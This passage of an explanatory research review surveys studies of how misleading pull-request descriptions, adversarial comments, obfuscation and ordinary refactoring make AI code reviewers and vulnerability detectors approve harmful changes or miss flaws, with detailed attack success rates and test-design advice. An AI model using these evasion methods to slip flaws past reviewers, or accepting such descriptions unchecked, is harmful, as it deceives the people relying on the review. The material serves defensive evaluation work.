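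In *SEVRA-BENCH*, the most effective descriptions relied on evidence outside the project, such as an earlier approval or a need to stay compatible with other software. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of changes with these descriptions. Descriptions were less effective when the change itself contradicted them. For example, when a description mentioned tests that weren't there, the GPT-5.4-nano agent often noticed and rejected the change.

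Melo and colleagues found that GLM-5, one of the stronger models, approved some code changes when the description claimed they had already been approved, but rejected more than 80% of those same changes under other descriptions. Part of that contrast would appear even if descriptions had no effect, because an agent that rejects most changes, but not consistently, will usually reject on another attempt the ones it happened to approve. Still, GLM-5 did worst with this kind of description, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the contrast.

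A misleading claim can work even when an agent is able to check it. Some descriptions said that a deleted security check was redundant because another part of the project did the same job. The agents had tools to look for that other protection, but they often repeated the explanation and approved the change without looking.

Claims that a model can't check don't always succeed either. Thornton's adversarial comments also cited past reviews and outside protections, but they failed. His prompt asked for flaws, so a model could report one without deciding whether the claimed protection existed. A model that has to approve or reject a change can't avoid that decision as easily. This may be why uncheckable claims had more effect in *SEVRA-BENCH*, though nobody has tested the two instructions on the same code.

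### Length and capability

The evidence on file length is weaker, because Cloudflare's large scripts differed from its small ones in more than size and none of these studies placed the same flaw in files of different lengths. The amount of misleading text has no consistent effect. In *CodeCrash*, accuracy declined as the number of misleading comments increased, whereas Cloudflare's models became more suspicious at 1,000 comments. Cloudflare's comments were probably easier to recognise as a trick because they were repeated appeals to an AI, while those in *CodeCrash* resembled ordinary descriptions of code.

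Melo and colleagues padded the description of a code change, rather than the file itself, by listing about ten harmless changes to distract from the dangerous one. Most agents handled these descriptions well because they could compare the list with the files that had actually changed, but Grok Code Fast rejected only 15% of the submissions.

More capable models were generally harder to mislead. The agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 outperformed the other five on every type of flaw in *SEVRA-BENCH*, by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 investigated more extensively than the rest, and Opus 4.7 explicitly described the deception in about a quarter of its reviews. In *CodeCrash*, misleading comments reduced the accuracy of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model by half and that of the largest by 15%.

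How much misleading text affects a model can depend on the kind of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9% of its accuracy when comments plainly contradicted the code, but 25% when given plausible false hints, twice as much as Llama 3.3 70B did. Among the newer models, GPT-5.5 still approved some harmful changes when the description gave a coherent reason for them, including a login change described as restoring the intended behaviour.

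## What do renaming, reformatting and obfuscation do to detection?

Renaming variables or reformatting code usually affects which flaws a detector finds more than how many. Heavier rewriting can make it miss most of them. In the broadest test so far, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried 19 kinds of behaviour-preserving change on 15 models, all since superseded. They report no tests of whether the rewritten programs still ran or still had their flaws, so the largest effects are uncertain.

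### Layout, data flow and control flow

Li and colleagues sort obfuscation into three classes:

- Layout obfuscation changes the surface of the code. The line `total = price + tax` might become `v1 = v2 + v3`. Deleting comments, removing indentation and swapping one kind of loop for another also belong here.
- Data-flow obfuscation changes how a program writes or stores its values. The line `limit = 10` might become `limit = 4 + 6`, or three separate variables might become one list.
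- Control-flow obfuscation changes the path through the program. Instead of doing one step and then the next, the program might run a loop that looks up a number to decide which step to do. This is called flattening.

Virtualisation is the most extreme control-flow technique. It turns the program's logic into a list of invented instructions and adds a small interpreter to run them, so a reader must understand the interpreter before the instructions make sense. Mixing languages, for instance by having a Python program call a routine written in C, is also a drastic change. Li and colleagues class it as layout obfuscation, although it changes much more than appearance.

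Conventional tools have trouble with obfuscated code too. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) cites earlier work in which obfuscation significantly reduced what static analysers could detect.

### Early tests on small models

Early research on renaming mostly used models such as CodeBERT, which were trained on source code but were far smaller than today's language models. Li and colleagues list more than a dozen attacks of this kind published since 2020. Nearly all changed names or layout, and the authors report that even simple renaming reduced detection accuracy. But many of these attacks searched for names that would change the model's answer, which ordinary renaming does not do. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found that unoptimised edits typically failed against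 larger models, but optimised ones often succeeded.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors* (Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga, University of Passau, October 2025) tested two small neural networks, neither of which is a large language model. The researchers took 42 snippets with cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in another person's browser, and applied several changes to each snippet at once, including renaming, splitting up strings of text and adding lines that do nothing. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 59.5% for one detector, VUDENC, and from 98.8% to 40.4% for the other, an earlier model by two of the same researchers.

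These drops exaggerate the effect, because the higher figures come from the detectors' original test sets, which included code without flaws, while all 42 altered snippets were flawed. The share of flaws found is a fairer comparison. It fell from 80.8% to 59.6% (25 of 42) for VUDENC and from 91.3% to 40.3% (17 of 42) for the other model. This comparison still uses two different sets of code, since Farasat and colleagues don't report how many of the 42 flaws the detectors found before the changes. Both detectors also read at most 200 tokens, so the added lines may have pushed some of the flawed code past that limit.

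Larger models seem less sensitive to renaming. In the master's thesis *Mitigating Vulnerability Leakage from LLMs for Secure Code Analysis*, Gülay (2025) tried to stop outside AI services from discovering flaws in private code. Gülay tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 on 400 C and Python snippets. Renaming and removing comments had small effects, while changing the control flow and adding dead code (code that never runs) reduced detection most. Encoding the whole program also disrupted detection, but the models could no longer tell what the program did.

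### Flaws lost and flaws gained

Li and colleagues started with 565 flawed files: 128 in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 210 in Python. None was longer than 500 lines. GPT-4o rewrote each one in 12 ways, some of which combined several of the 19 techniques. The 15 models came from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families and included GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

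Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the models under test, scored each answer from 1 to 4 after a check on 100 test cases. An answer got a 1 if it reported no flaw, 2 if it reported only wrong ones, 3 if only the right one, and 4 if the right one along with others. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as detections. A model therefore got no credit for calling a file vulnerable without naming the right type of flaw, but it could improve its chances by listing many types.

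In this study, a downgrade is an induced miss, and an upgrade is the reverse. The table below gives both as shares of all cases, where a case is one model's answer to one rewritten file. The baseline is the average of the 15 models' published scores. Dividing the downgrade share by the baseline gives the approximate attack success rate.

| Language | Baseline detection rate | Downgrades | Upgrades | Attack success rate |
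|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| C++ | 19.1% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 14.6% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |
| Python | 17.1% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |

The net loss in detections was under three percentage points in every language, because upgrades made up for most of the downgrades. But an average rewrite of a C file hid more than half of the flaws that the models had reported in the originals, and most of the newly found flaws were in other files.

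Relative to the baseline, Solidity was the least affected of the four languages. Li and colleagues consider it the most sensitive because it had the most downgrades, but the models had found far more flaws in Solidity to begin with, so there were more detections to downgrade.

Li and colleagues suggest that upgrades happen when obfuscation removes misleading surface cues and makes the model focus on the flaw. That may be true in some cases, but upgrades could also happen because a model's answers vary between runs. The models missed about 85% of the C flaws at baseline, and only about one in twelve of those became upgrades. They set the models' randomness close to zero, but they don't report any repeat runs on the original files.

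Obfuscation also made some models report flaws more often without making them much better at identifying the actual flaw. Qwen2.5-14B reported a flaw in 39% of the original C files and 80% of the renamed ones. It named the right type in only 8% of the originals and 17% of the renamed files, so most of the extra reports didn't identify the right type. The test included no repaired files, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

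### The strongest effects

Li and colleagues report that virtualisation had an attack success rate of about 80% on C and C++, and that mixing languages came second at about 75%. The same discussion also lists calls to another language among the changes with weaker effects, which isn't entirely consistent with the second result.

DeepSeek-R1's results on the 143 C files, which come from a dataset named PrimeVul, show what such percentages mean in practice.

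| Version of the C files | Detection rate | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | about 41 |
| Comments deleted | 35% | 50 |
| Names replaced | 24% | about 34 |
| Control flow flattened | 30% | 43 |
| Calls to another language added | 16% | 23 |
| Virtualised | 5% | 7 |

Virtualisation cut DeepSeek-R1's detections from 41 to seven. The attack success rate was at least 83%, and would be higher if some of those seven flaws were not among the original 41. Deleting comments added about nine detections, but so many answers changed in both directions that the gain could be due to chance.

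Low baselines make such effects easy to misread. GPT-3.5 found only 8% of the C flaws (11 or 12 files), so one file changes its detection rate by 0.7 percentage points but its attack success rate by 8 or 9. When its detection rate rose from 8% to 13% after comment deletion, that was a relative increase of about 60%, but only about seven more files. A small change in percentage points can also be a large relative loss. GPT-4o fell only 13 points after virtualisation, from 16% to 3%, but lost about 19 of its 23 detections.

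The effect of virtualisation varied greatly by language. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate on Solidity dropped only from 78% to 74%. The Solidity files averaged 35 lines and the C files 256, so length may partly explain the difference. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) reports that virtualised programs are often too long for standard language models to process at once, although that work concerns compiled programs, not source code.

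### Were the flaws still there?

The results also depend on whether GPT-4o rewrote the files correctly. Li and colleagues instructed it to preserve what the code did and to make sure the code would still compile and run. They say they checked every rewritten file by hand, which would be 6,780 files (12 versions of 565), and corrected any errors. They don't report how many files needed correction, whether they compiled or ran any of them, or whether they tested that an attacker could still exploit the flaws.

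Even simple automated edits can break code. When Sun and colleagues used a program to rename identifiers, about 9% of the functions that had compiled before no longer did. Virtualising a C file is much harder, because GPT-4o would have to write an interpreter and then translate the whole program for it without error. It could easily remove the flaw by mistake. Such mistakes are most likely in the most drastic rewrites, which also have the largest reported effects. The figures of 80% and 75% may therefore be too high, though nobody can tell by how much without testing the files.

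### Model size, reasoning and agents

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) lost more detections, and that increasing size beyond that point helped little. But in their summary of the same results, they describe the larger models as less stable. Only two of the 15 models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, and both were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, so any difference could be due to the model family rather than size.

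Their statements about Qwen also conflict. They rank DeepSeek as the least stable family, followed by Llama, OpenAI and Qwen, which would make Qwen the most stable, but the next sentence describes Qwen as particularly susceptible. Part of the confusion may come from comparing downgrades without accounting for how many flaws each model found before the code was changed. A model that finds 8% of the flaws can lose at most 8 percentage points, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could lose up to 29 on the C files. A good detector can therefore look less robust than a poor one.

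The study also concludes that reasoning models generally do better on the original code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, are more prone to downgrades after obfuscation. Its table doesn't support the first claim. In six pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they had reasoning training, each compared across four languages, the reasoning model scored higher on the original code in only 8 of 24 comparisons and lower in 13. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that reasoning-tuned models coped better with obfuscated code, which conflicts with the second claim. But it measured how well models understood code, not how well they detected flaws, so both results could be correct.

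The study's two agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and Codex running GPT-5-Codex, generally detected more flaws than the 15 models did, both before and after obfuscation. Li and colleagues call the agents substantially more robust in one place, but elsewhere they describe obfuscation's effect on agents as almost identical to its effect on the other models.

The agent test was too small to settle this. It used ten files per language: the five on which the 15 models had lost the most detections and the five on which they had gained the most. With only five files in each group, one file changes a group's result by 20 percentage points. Choosing files on which other models did unusually badly also makes any newly tested system look steadier by comparison. The agents' clearest weakness was in Solidity with embedded assembly, a low-level language close to machine instructions. In the five files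 chosen for lost detections, Copilot missed two flaws it had found in the original versions, and Codex missed three.

### What a model loses when names disappear

Renaming removes information about what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by replacing the names in Python code. GPT-4o recognised one program as Minesweeper when it had its original names, but after they were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line without identifying the game.

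GPT-4o's scores for summarising a set of similar programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 on a 100-point scale, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores for summarising short solutions to programming puzzles changed much less, with GPT-4o's falling from 73.4 to 70.1. Puzzle solutions tend to have uninformative names such as `a` and `n` to begin with, and a familiar algorithm is often recognisable from its structure.

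This suggests that renaming should matter most for flaws that depend on the programmer's intention. A model can detect a write past the end of a block of memory whatever the variables are called, but it may need a name like `isAdmin` to identify that a function should check who is using it.

Renaming also made the models worse at predicting a program's output, even though names don't affect it. On the puzzle solutions, names made of similar-looking characters lowered the average accuracy of four models by about 14 percentage points. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, lowered it by only about 3 points. Some of the loss may therefore come from the models mixing up names that look alike, rather than from the names losing their meaning.

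Le and colleagues found evidence that familiar names also help a model recall code it saw in training. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model returned the answer to the old, published input. On the puzzle solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with the lookalike names and twice with the misleading ones.

Memorisation could also affect vulnerability tests, because many of their files come from public projects whose flaws are described online. A model might recognise a well-known function by its name and recall its flaw. Renaming the function would then lower the model's score by preventing that recall, and the drop would be as much evidence of an inflated baseline as of a successful attack. Li and colleagues report no check for this.

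Newer research suggests that models still depend on names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that models gave names too much weight in all four of its main tasks, and that the prompts and fine-tuning tested did not remove the problem. In an additional test, where the lines around a variable were enough to work out the answer, the effects were smaller and went in both directions.

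*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that resisted Thornton's comments. When asked to make obfuscated code readable again, the model sometimes kept a wrong name even in answers that correctly described what the code did. The study did not measure whether this leads to missed flaws.

### Ordinary refactoring and the models of 2026

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026) is the most relevant test of current models. It gave agents real software projects with a known flaw. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. The study tested six models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

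The idea for the study came from a chance pattern in earlier results, where an agent would find a flaw in one version of a project but miss the same flaw in the next, although both versions did the same thing. In the networking library Mongoose, for example, the agent found the flaw before a programmer moved a few repeated steps into a separate function. After the change, it followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

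Zhu and colleagues therefore collected common kinds of refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, from the histories of real C and C++ projects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied 21 of these to the test projects without being given the flaws' locations. The researchers then rebuilt each project, ran its own tests and replayed the input known to trigger the flaw. These checks give much stronger evidence that the flaw survived than Li and colleagues provide, although a project's tests can't cover everything it does.

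| Code given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Conventional obfuscation, average | 49.7% |
| Ordinary refactoring, average | 36.8% |

Across all six models, refactoring reduced the average success rate from 32.8% to 20.4%. Combining two or three kinds of refactoring reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to as little as 20.0%. As in the older study, refactoring sometimes raised the success rate. One kind raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%, while another reduced it to zero. Several of these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each may be based on as few as 30 attempts.

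Tidy refactoring hurt the agent's performance more than deliberate obfuscation did. Zhu and colleagues argue that conventional obfuscation leaves recognisable patterns that an agent can undo, whereas refactored code looks like any other code. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol which change they had made, its success rate recovered by an average of 25.9 percentage points on obfuscated code but by only 3.5 on refactored code. Even with four times the usual budget, the agent still did 19.8 points worse on the changed projects than on the originals.

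Zhu and colleagues present refactoring as a way to protect software from attackers who use AI to find flaws. It could equally help someone hide a flaw from a defender's detector, and a reviewer would have little reason to suspect such a change. But their figures don't directly measure how often a detector would miss a flaw. Producing a working crash is harder than reporting a problem, and in about 80% of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted an input that triggered nothing. In some of those cases, the agent may have found the right part of the code but failed to build the input. GPT-5.6 Sol had also already solved these tasks at a high reasoning setting, so its success rates on them are weak evidence of how often it would find flaws in other software.

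## Why do reported effects range from almost nothing to almost total?

Reported effects vary because researchers give their attackers different powers and measure success differently. An attacker who writes one comment in advance rarely succeeds, while one who can try dozens of comments and read the detector's answers usually does. The same results can also look like a serious attack or no attack, depending on the measure. Since few of these studies repeated their runs on unchanged code, some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

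### Lost detections and net change

Thornton's result for Llama 3.3 70B shows how much the reported effect depends on the measure. With adversarial comments, the model lost 12 of its 72 detections and gained 11 others. The attack success rate is 16.7%, but the net change is a loss of one percentage point.

Both figures are correct. An attacker with one flaw to hide needs the attack success rate, while a security team needs the net change to estimate how many more flaws it would miss if all its code contained such comments.

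Random losses and gains tend to cancel out in the net change, but the attack success rate counts only losses, so it will usually be above zero even if the comments do nothing. It also starts from the flaws that the model caught in one particular run, some of which it caught by luck and would miss in a second run even without the comments.

Thornton bases his conclusions on net changes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru report attack success rates and don't count newly found flaws. Sun and colleagues do the same. They also report a fall in the overall detection rate, but they calculate it from the losses alone.

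### Variation on unchanged code

Several studies have measured how much a detector's findings vary when the code doesn't change. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells a static analyser, and they used that analyser's findings as the reference list. Counting each configuration separately, the models found 158 reference flaws at least once and 134 of those in all five runs. The share found every time ranged from 74% for Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 at medium.

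These counts show how large an effect can appear without any attack. Suppose a researcher treated one of the five runs as the original and another as the attacked version, although the code was identical. A flaw found in *k* of the five runs has a *k*(5 − *k*)/20 chance of being found in the first chosen run and missed in the second. However often each of the 24 unstable flaws was found, the average "attack success rate" would be about 3% to 5%, or 5% to 9% for Opus 4.7 alone.

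The attack success rate against the five commercial models Thornton tested was about 3%, which this kind of variation alone could produce. The comparison is rough because the models, code and scoring differed.

Less obvious findings vary more. Of the 161 reports Tal and colleagues counted that did not match the reference list, half appeared in only one of the five runs. Some of the 161 were false alarms, and at least one was probably a real flaw that Snyk's analyser had missed. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an agent using gpt-5-mini on Pillow, an image-processing library for Python. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but only 56 of the 243 distinct findings appeared in all ten. A second run added 32 new findings on average, so it must have missed about as many from the first run, or roughly a quarter of that run's findings, though many may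 not have been real flaws.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs, although Gemini came close.

A model's total can stay steady while its individual results change. In Thornton's test, Llama's total moved by one point even though 23 of its verdicts changed. The same could have happened in *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), which seems to show that results are stable between runs. It measured how often DeepSeek-V3 wrote secure code, with the model's randomness set to zero, and the rate varied by at most 0.38% over five runs.

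Showing the bare code to the three open models in that test a second time would have required only 300 more answers and shown roughly how much of the attack success rate against them was due to chance. The results for Wu and Nita-Rotaru's fixed comment need the same check.

### Reading a non-significant result

Thornton tested his net changes with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It compares the number of losses with the number of gains, using only the programs on which the verdict changed. If the comments made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

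DeepSeek Chat lost one detection and gained five. Six coin tosses can fall in 64 equally likely ways, and 14 of these are at least as uneven as one against five:

- 1 way gives no losses.
- 6 ways give one loss.
- 6 ways give five losses.
- 1 way gives six losses.

The p-value is therefore 14/64, or 0.219, which means a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

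For Llama, the p-value is 1.000 because the 23 changes split as evenly as possible, into 12 losses and 11 gains. The comments could still have affected the results, since the p-value would be the same if they had caused all 23 changes by hiding 12 flaws and drawing attention to 11 others.

The test also can't produce a significant result for a model with five or fewer changed verdicts, because even five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.0625. Claude Opus 4.6 changed one verdict and GPT-5.2 changed five. Thornton argues that 100 programs are enough to detect a fall of five percentage points, his threshold for practical importance, but his calculation uses a looser significance threshold of 0.10 and assumes the low miss rates of the commercial models. For Llama's result to be significant, at least 17 of its 23 changed verdicts would have had to be losses, a net fall of at least 11 points.

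A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value here, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For *b* losses and *c* gains among *n* programs, an approximate 95% interval for the net loss is:

`(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n`

For Llama, this gives a fall of 1 ± 9.4 percentage points, so the comments may have made detection from about 8 points better to 10 points worse. This is compatible with both no effect and a fall twice as large as Thornton's threshold. For Sonar Pro, which had 75 usable pairs, the interval runs from about 3 points better to 11 points worse.

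The evidence is much stronger for Claude Opus 4.6. It lost only one of its 95 detections, which makes a true attack success rate above about 6% unlikely for these comments on this kind of program. Thornton's conclusion that comments had little effect is therefore well supported for some of his models but weakly for others, even though none of the eight results was statistically significant.

To show that an attack has no important effect, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall inside it. If a detector changed its verdicts as often as Llama did, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 350 programs, and plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,200.

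### Success in any of several attempts

Some studies give the attacker several attempts and count a success if any of them works, which raises the success rate. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of hiding a flaw, independently of the others. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 41% of the time, even though each attempt still has only a 10% chance.

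The two highest sets of results both use this kind of measure. Sun and colleagues found that optimised edits defeated 44% of GPT-5-mini's detections and at least 87% of five other models' detections. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that adaptive comments defeated over 90% of prior detections on each of four detectors, compared with 2.6% to 17.3% for a fixed comment.

Sun and colleagues tried five edits on each function and counted the attack as a success if any of them worked. Against GPT-5-mini, the individual edits defeated between 11% and 28% of detections. Together they defeated 44%, less than the 66% expected if their successes had been independent, because the edits often worked on the same functions. The 44% applies to an attacker who can submit all five versions or find out which one works. An attacker who had to choose one edit in advance would have succeeded at most 28% of the time.

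Wu and Nita-Rotaru allowed up to 60 comments for each flaw. The first ten combined defeated 43% to 100% of detections, depending on the detector, and further attempts raised the range to 91%–100%.

With so many attempts, chance misses could add up too. If a detector randomly missed a particular flaw in 2% of runs, it would have a 70% chance of missing it at least once in 60 runs on the unaltered code. In practice, random misses would be concentrated in the less obvious flaws, so the figure across all flaws would probably be lower. The main results include no matching series of repeat runs on uncommented code, so readers can't tell from them how much chance contributed.

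Chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though. Averaged over the four detectors, each of the ten kinds of opening comment defeated 15% to 37% of detections on its own. Most of these rates are well above those for the fixed comment. One detector missed every flaw at least once within the first ten attempts.

Counting any success is reasonable if the attacker can keep trying. When a detector reviews every new submission and one clean verdict is enough to merge the code, even random misses help a persistent attacker. But that figure is a poor guide to an attacker's chances in a single attempt, and it shouldn't be compared directly with a result like Thornton's.

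### The studies side by side

The table compares these experiments with the obfuscation study by Li and colleagues and the malicious-script test in Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026).

| Study | Attacker | Task | Models | Baseline detection rate | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton | Wrote the comments in advance | Find the flaw in a short file | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and six others | 53% to 96% | Net change: 4 points down to 5 points up |
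| Cloudflare | Scattered 20 fixed comments through each script | Decide whether a script is malicious | Seven unnamed models | 68% on average | Net change: 0.6 points down |
| Li and colleagues | Had GPT-4o rewrite the code in advance | Name the type of flaw in a file | 15 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 15% to 58%, by language | Lost detections as a share of all cases: 7.5% to 10.7% |
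| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, fixed | Added one short comment | Decide whether a C or C++ function is vulnerable | Four detectors, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models | 78% to 92% | Attack success rate: 2.6% to 17.3% |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru, adaptive | Tried up to 60 comments and read the answers | Same as above | Same as above | 84% to 92% | Attack success rate, any comment: 91.2% to 100% |
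| Sun and colleagues | Optimised five edits, on another model or on the target | Decide whether a C or C++ function is vulnerable | GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and four open models | 22% to 99% | Attack success rate, any edit: 44% for GPT-5-mini, at least 87% for the rest |

Wu and Nita-Rotaru's two rows are the most useful comparison because the detectors, flaws and basic measure are the same. The detector built on GPT-4o-mini lost 2.6% of its detections to the fixed comment and 95.5% to the adaptive ones, a gap that differences in models or code can't explain.

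The same pattern appeared in the earlier study of pull requests, where fixed descriptions almost never changed a reviewer's decision but descriptions revised in response to the reviewer's answers nearly always did. However, the adaptive attacker in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study had more attempts as well as more information. Nobody has tested 60 varied comments written without feedback, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from feedback and how much from the extra attempts.

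Attacks can succeed without feedback from the target. Sun and colleagues attacked GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini with edits optimised on a different model, and the edits often worked. Random renaming without optimisation defeated only 7% to 30% of detections across the tested models. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised text often looks unnatural and that ordinary style checks might catch it, whereas Thornton required comments that would seem plausible to human colleagues.

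The attack success rate can also be high for a detector that found few flaws in the first place. Before the attack, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported only 22% of the flaws, and the edits then made it miss 99% of those.

### Common research pitfalls

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) identifies nine common problems in research on language models and security. All 72 of the peer-reviewed papers it examined from 2023 and 2024 had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these problems. The studies in the table are more recent, but several of the same problems apply to them.

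The most common problem, clearly present in 74% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model. Evertz and colleagues tested how much this matters by trying to make models reveal a secret key. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, can make an even bigger difference. In one setup, attacks on CodeLlama 7B succeeded 18% of the time without quantisation and 70% of the time with the most severe kind of quantisation.

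Cloudflare doesn't name the models it tested, so nobody can repeat its test on them. Thornton gives names and settings, but he ran a quantised version of Qwen 2.5 72B and a full-precision version of Llama 3.3 70B, so differences between their results may not come from the models themselves.

Almost half of the papers drew conclusions about models they hadn't tested. Thornton, for example, suggests that models trained to follow instructions in general resist adversarial comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru claim broadly that detectors based on language models are highly vulnerable, but they tested only GPT-4o and smaller models, all well behind the leading models of 2026.

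A model may also never receive the flawed lines if the code exceeds its input limit. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers used at least one model limited to 512 tokens, and about half of the vulnerable functions in three widely used datasets were longer than that. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using only functions that fitted within a limit of 4,096 tokens, but Cloudflare couldn't avoid it for its largest scripts.

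Training data can inflate the baseline if it includes the test questions. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test set to a small model's training data, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed flaws and false alarms, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They then tested whether seven larger models had memorised PrimeVul, the dataset that supplied Li and colleagues' C files and 3,000 of Sun and colleagues' 5,000 functions. None of the models could complete any of 100 sampled functions or 100 descriptions of code changes. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but a model could still have learned that a particular function had a flaw.

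Another problem is that some studies use one language model to label data or grade another without enough checking. Wu and Nita-Rotaru used GPT-5-mini to check whether each of 145 generated programs contained a real flaw, and it rejected 17. If it wrongly approved any of the others, detectors that correctly called them safe would have been marked wrong. The programs had at least compiled and passed any available tests.

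*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) points out that a model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. This is a particular concern with Sun and colleagues' results because the team counted verdicts without checking the reasons. GPT-5-mini flagged 74% of the vulnerable functions but also 54% of the harmless ones.

Some of the defeated "detections" may therefore have been flags the model would have raised on almost any similar function. Sun and colleagues checked that harmless functions the model had already cleared stayed cleared after the edits. That check can't show whether the edits also removed false alarms. If they did, that would suggest the edits made the model less willing to flag code in general.

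### A fair test

A fair test would have to separate the effect of the attack from random variation, a weak baseline and a change in how readily the detector flags code. It would need the following:

1. **Real flaws and their repairs.** The test should use code published after the model's training data ends, with a repaired version of each flawed file to measure false alarms. After every edit, researchers should run the program and confirm that the flaw still works. About 350 flaws would be a reasonable minimum for detectors that vary as much as Llama did.
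2. **A fully specified detector.** Researchers should record the exact model version, date, quantisation, prompt and settings, and check that each file fits in the context window. They should repeat the test with several prompts, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.
3. **Repeated runs.** Each version of the code should go through the detector about ten times, with the original and altered versions mixed together in case the provider changes the model during the test. An attack that reduces a flaw's detection from ten runs out of ten to two has clearly worked. A change from six to five probably means nothing.
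4. **A harmless edit for comparison.** Some files should receive a neutral comment of the same length as the adversarial one, or an ordinary rewrite. Otherwise, a detector that reacts to any change in the file will seem to be reacting to the deception.
5. **Scoring by the actual flaw.** A detection should count only if the answer gives the right type of flaw and the right location. The people or models doing the scoring shouldn't know which version of the code an answer came from, and people should check a sample of any automated scores.
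6. **Separate attackers with a stated number of attempts.** Fixed and adaptive attacks need separate results, with success rates after one attempt, five attempts and so on. The harmless edits should get the same number of attempts, to show how many misses repetition produces by itself.
7. **Complete results.** The report should give losses, gains and false alarms with confidence intervals, and state the smallest effect that matters before the test begins. Publishing every verdict would let other researchers calculate whichever measure they need.

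Testing the fixed attack alone on 350 flawed files and their repairs, with three versions of each file and ten runs per version, would require 21,000 answers from a single detector. Thornton's entire study, including his tests of defences, consisted of 14,012 evaluations across eight models.

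## Why are race conditions and timing flaws hard to find by reading code?

A race condition is hard to find by reading because every line can be correct and the program can still fail if the lines run in a certain order. A timing flaw is hard to find because the code returns the right answer, and only its running time reveals a secret. Thornton concludes, from very few programs, that these flaws and complex authorisation logic threaten AI code review more than deceptive comments do. In a larger test, the best models of early 2026 found nearly all the races in short programs, while several weaker models missed around half or more.

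### A check that goes out of date

Some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. Before such a program opens a file for a user, it has to check that the user is allowed to read it. In Python, that might look like this:

```
if os.access(path, os.R_OK):
    f = open(path)
```

The first line checks whether the user is allowed to read the file called `path`. The second line opens whatever file has that name by then, which may be a different one.

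| Moment | The program | The user | File with that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks permission and gets a yes | | the user's own file |
| 2 | | replaces the file | someone else's private file |
| 3 | opens the file | | someone else's private file |

Both lines do what the programmer intended, and the program works correctly unless the replacement happens between them. This flaw is called time-of-check to time-of-use (CWE-367). The usual fix is to open the file first and then check the open file, so a later change of name has no effect.

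The number of possible orderings grows very quickly. Suppose two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, take ten steps each. Each thread's own steps stay in order, so an ordering is fixed once we know which 10 of the 20 positions belong to the first thread:

`20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756`

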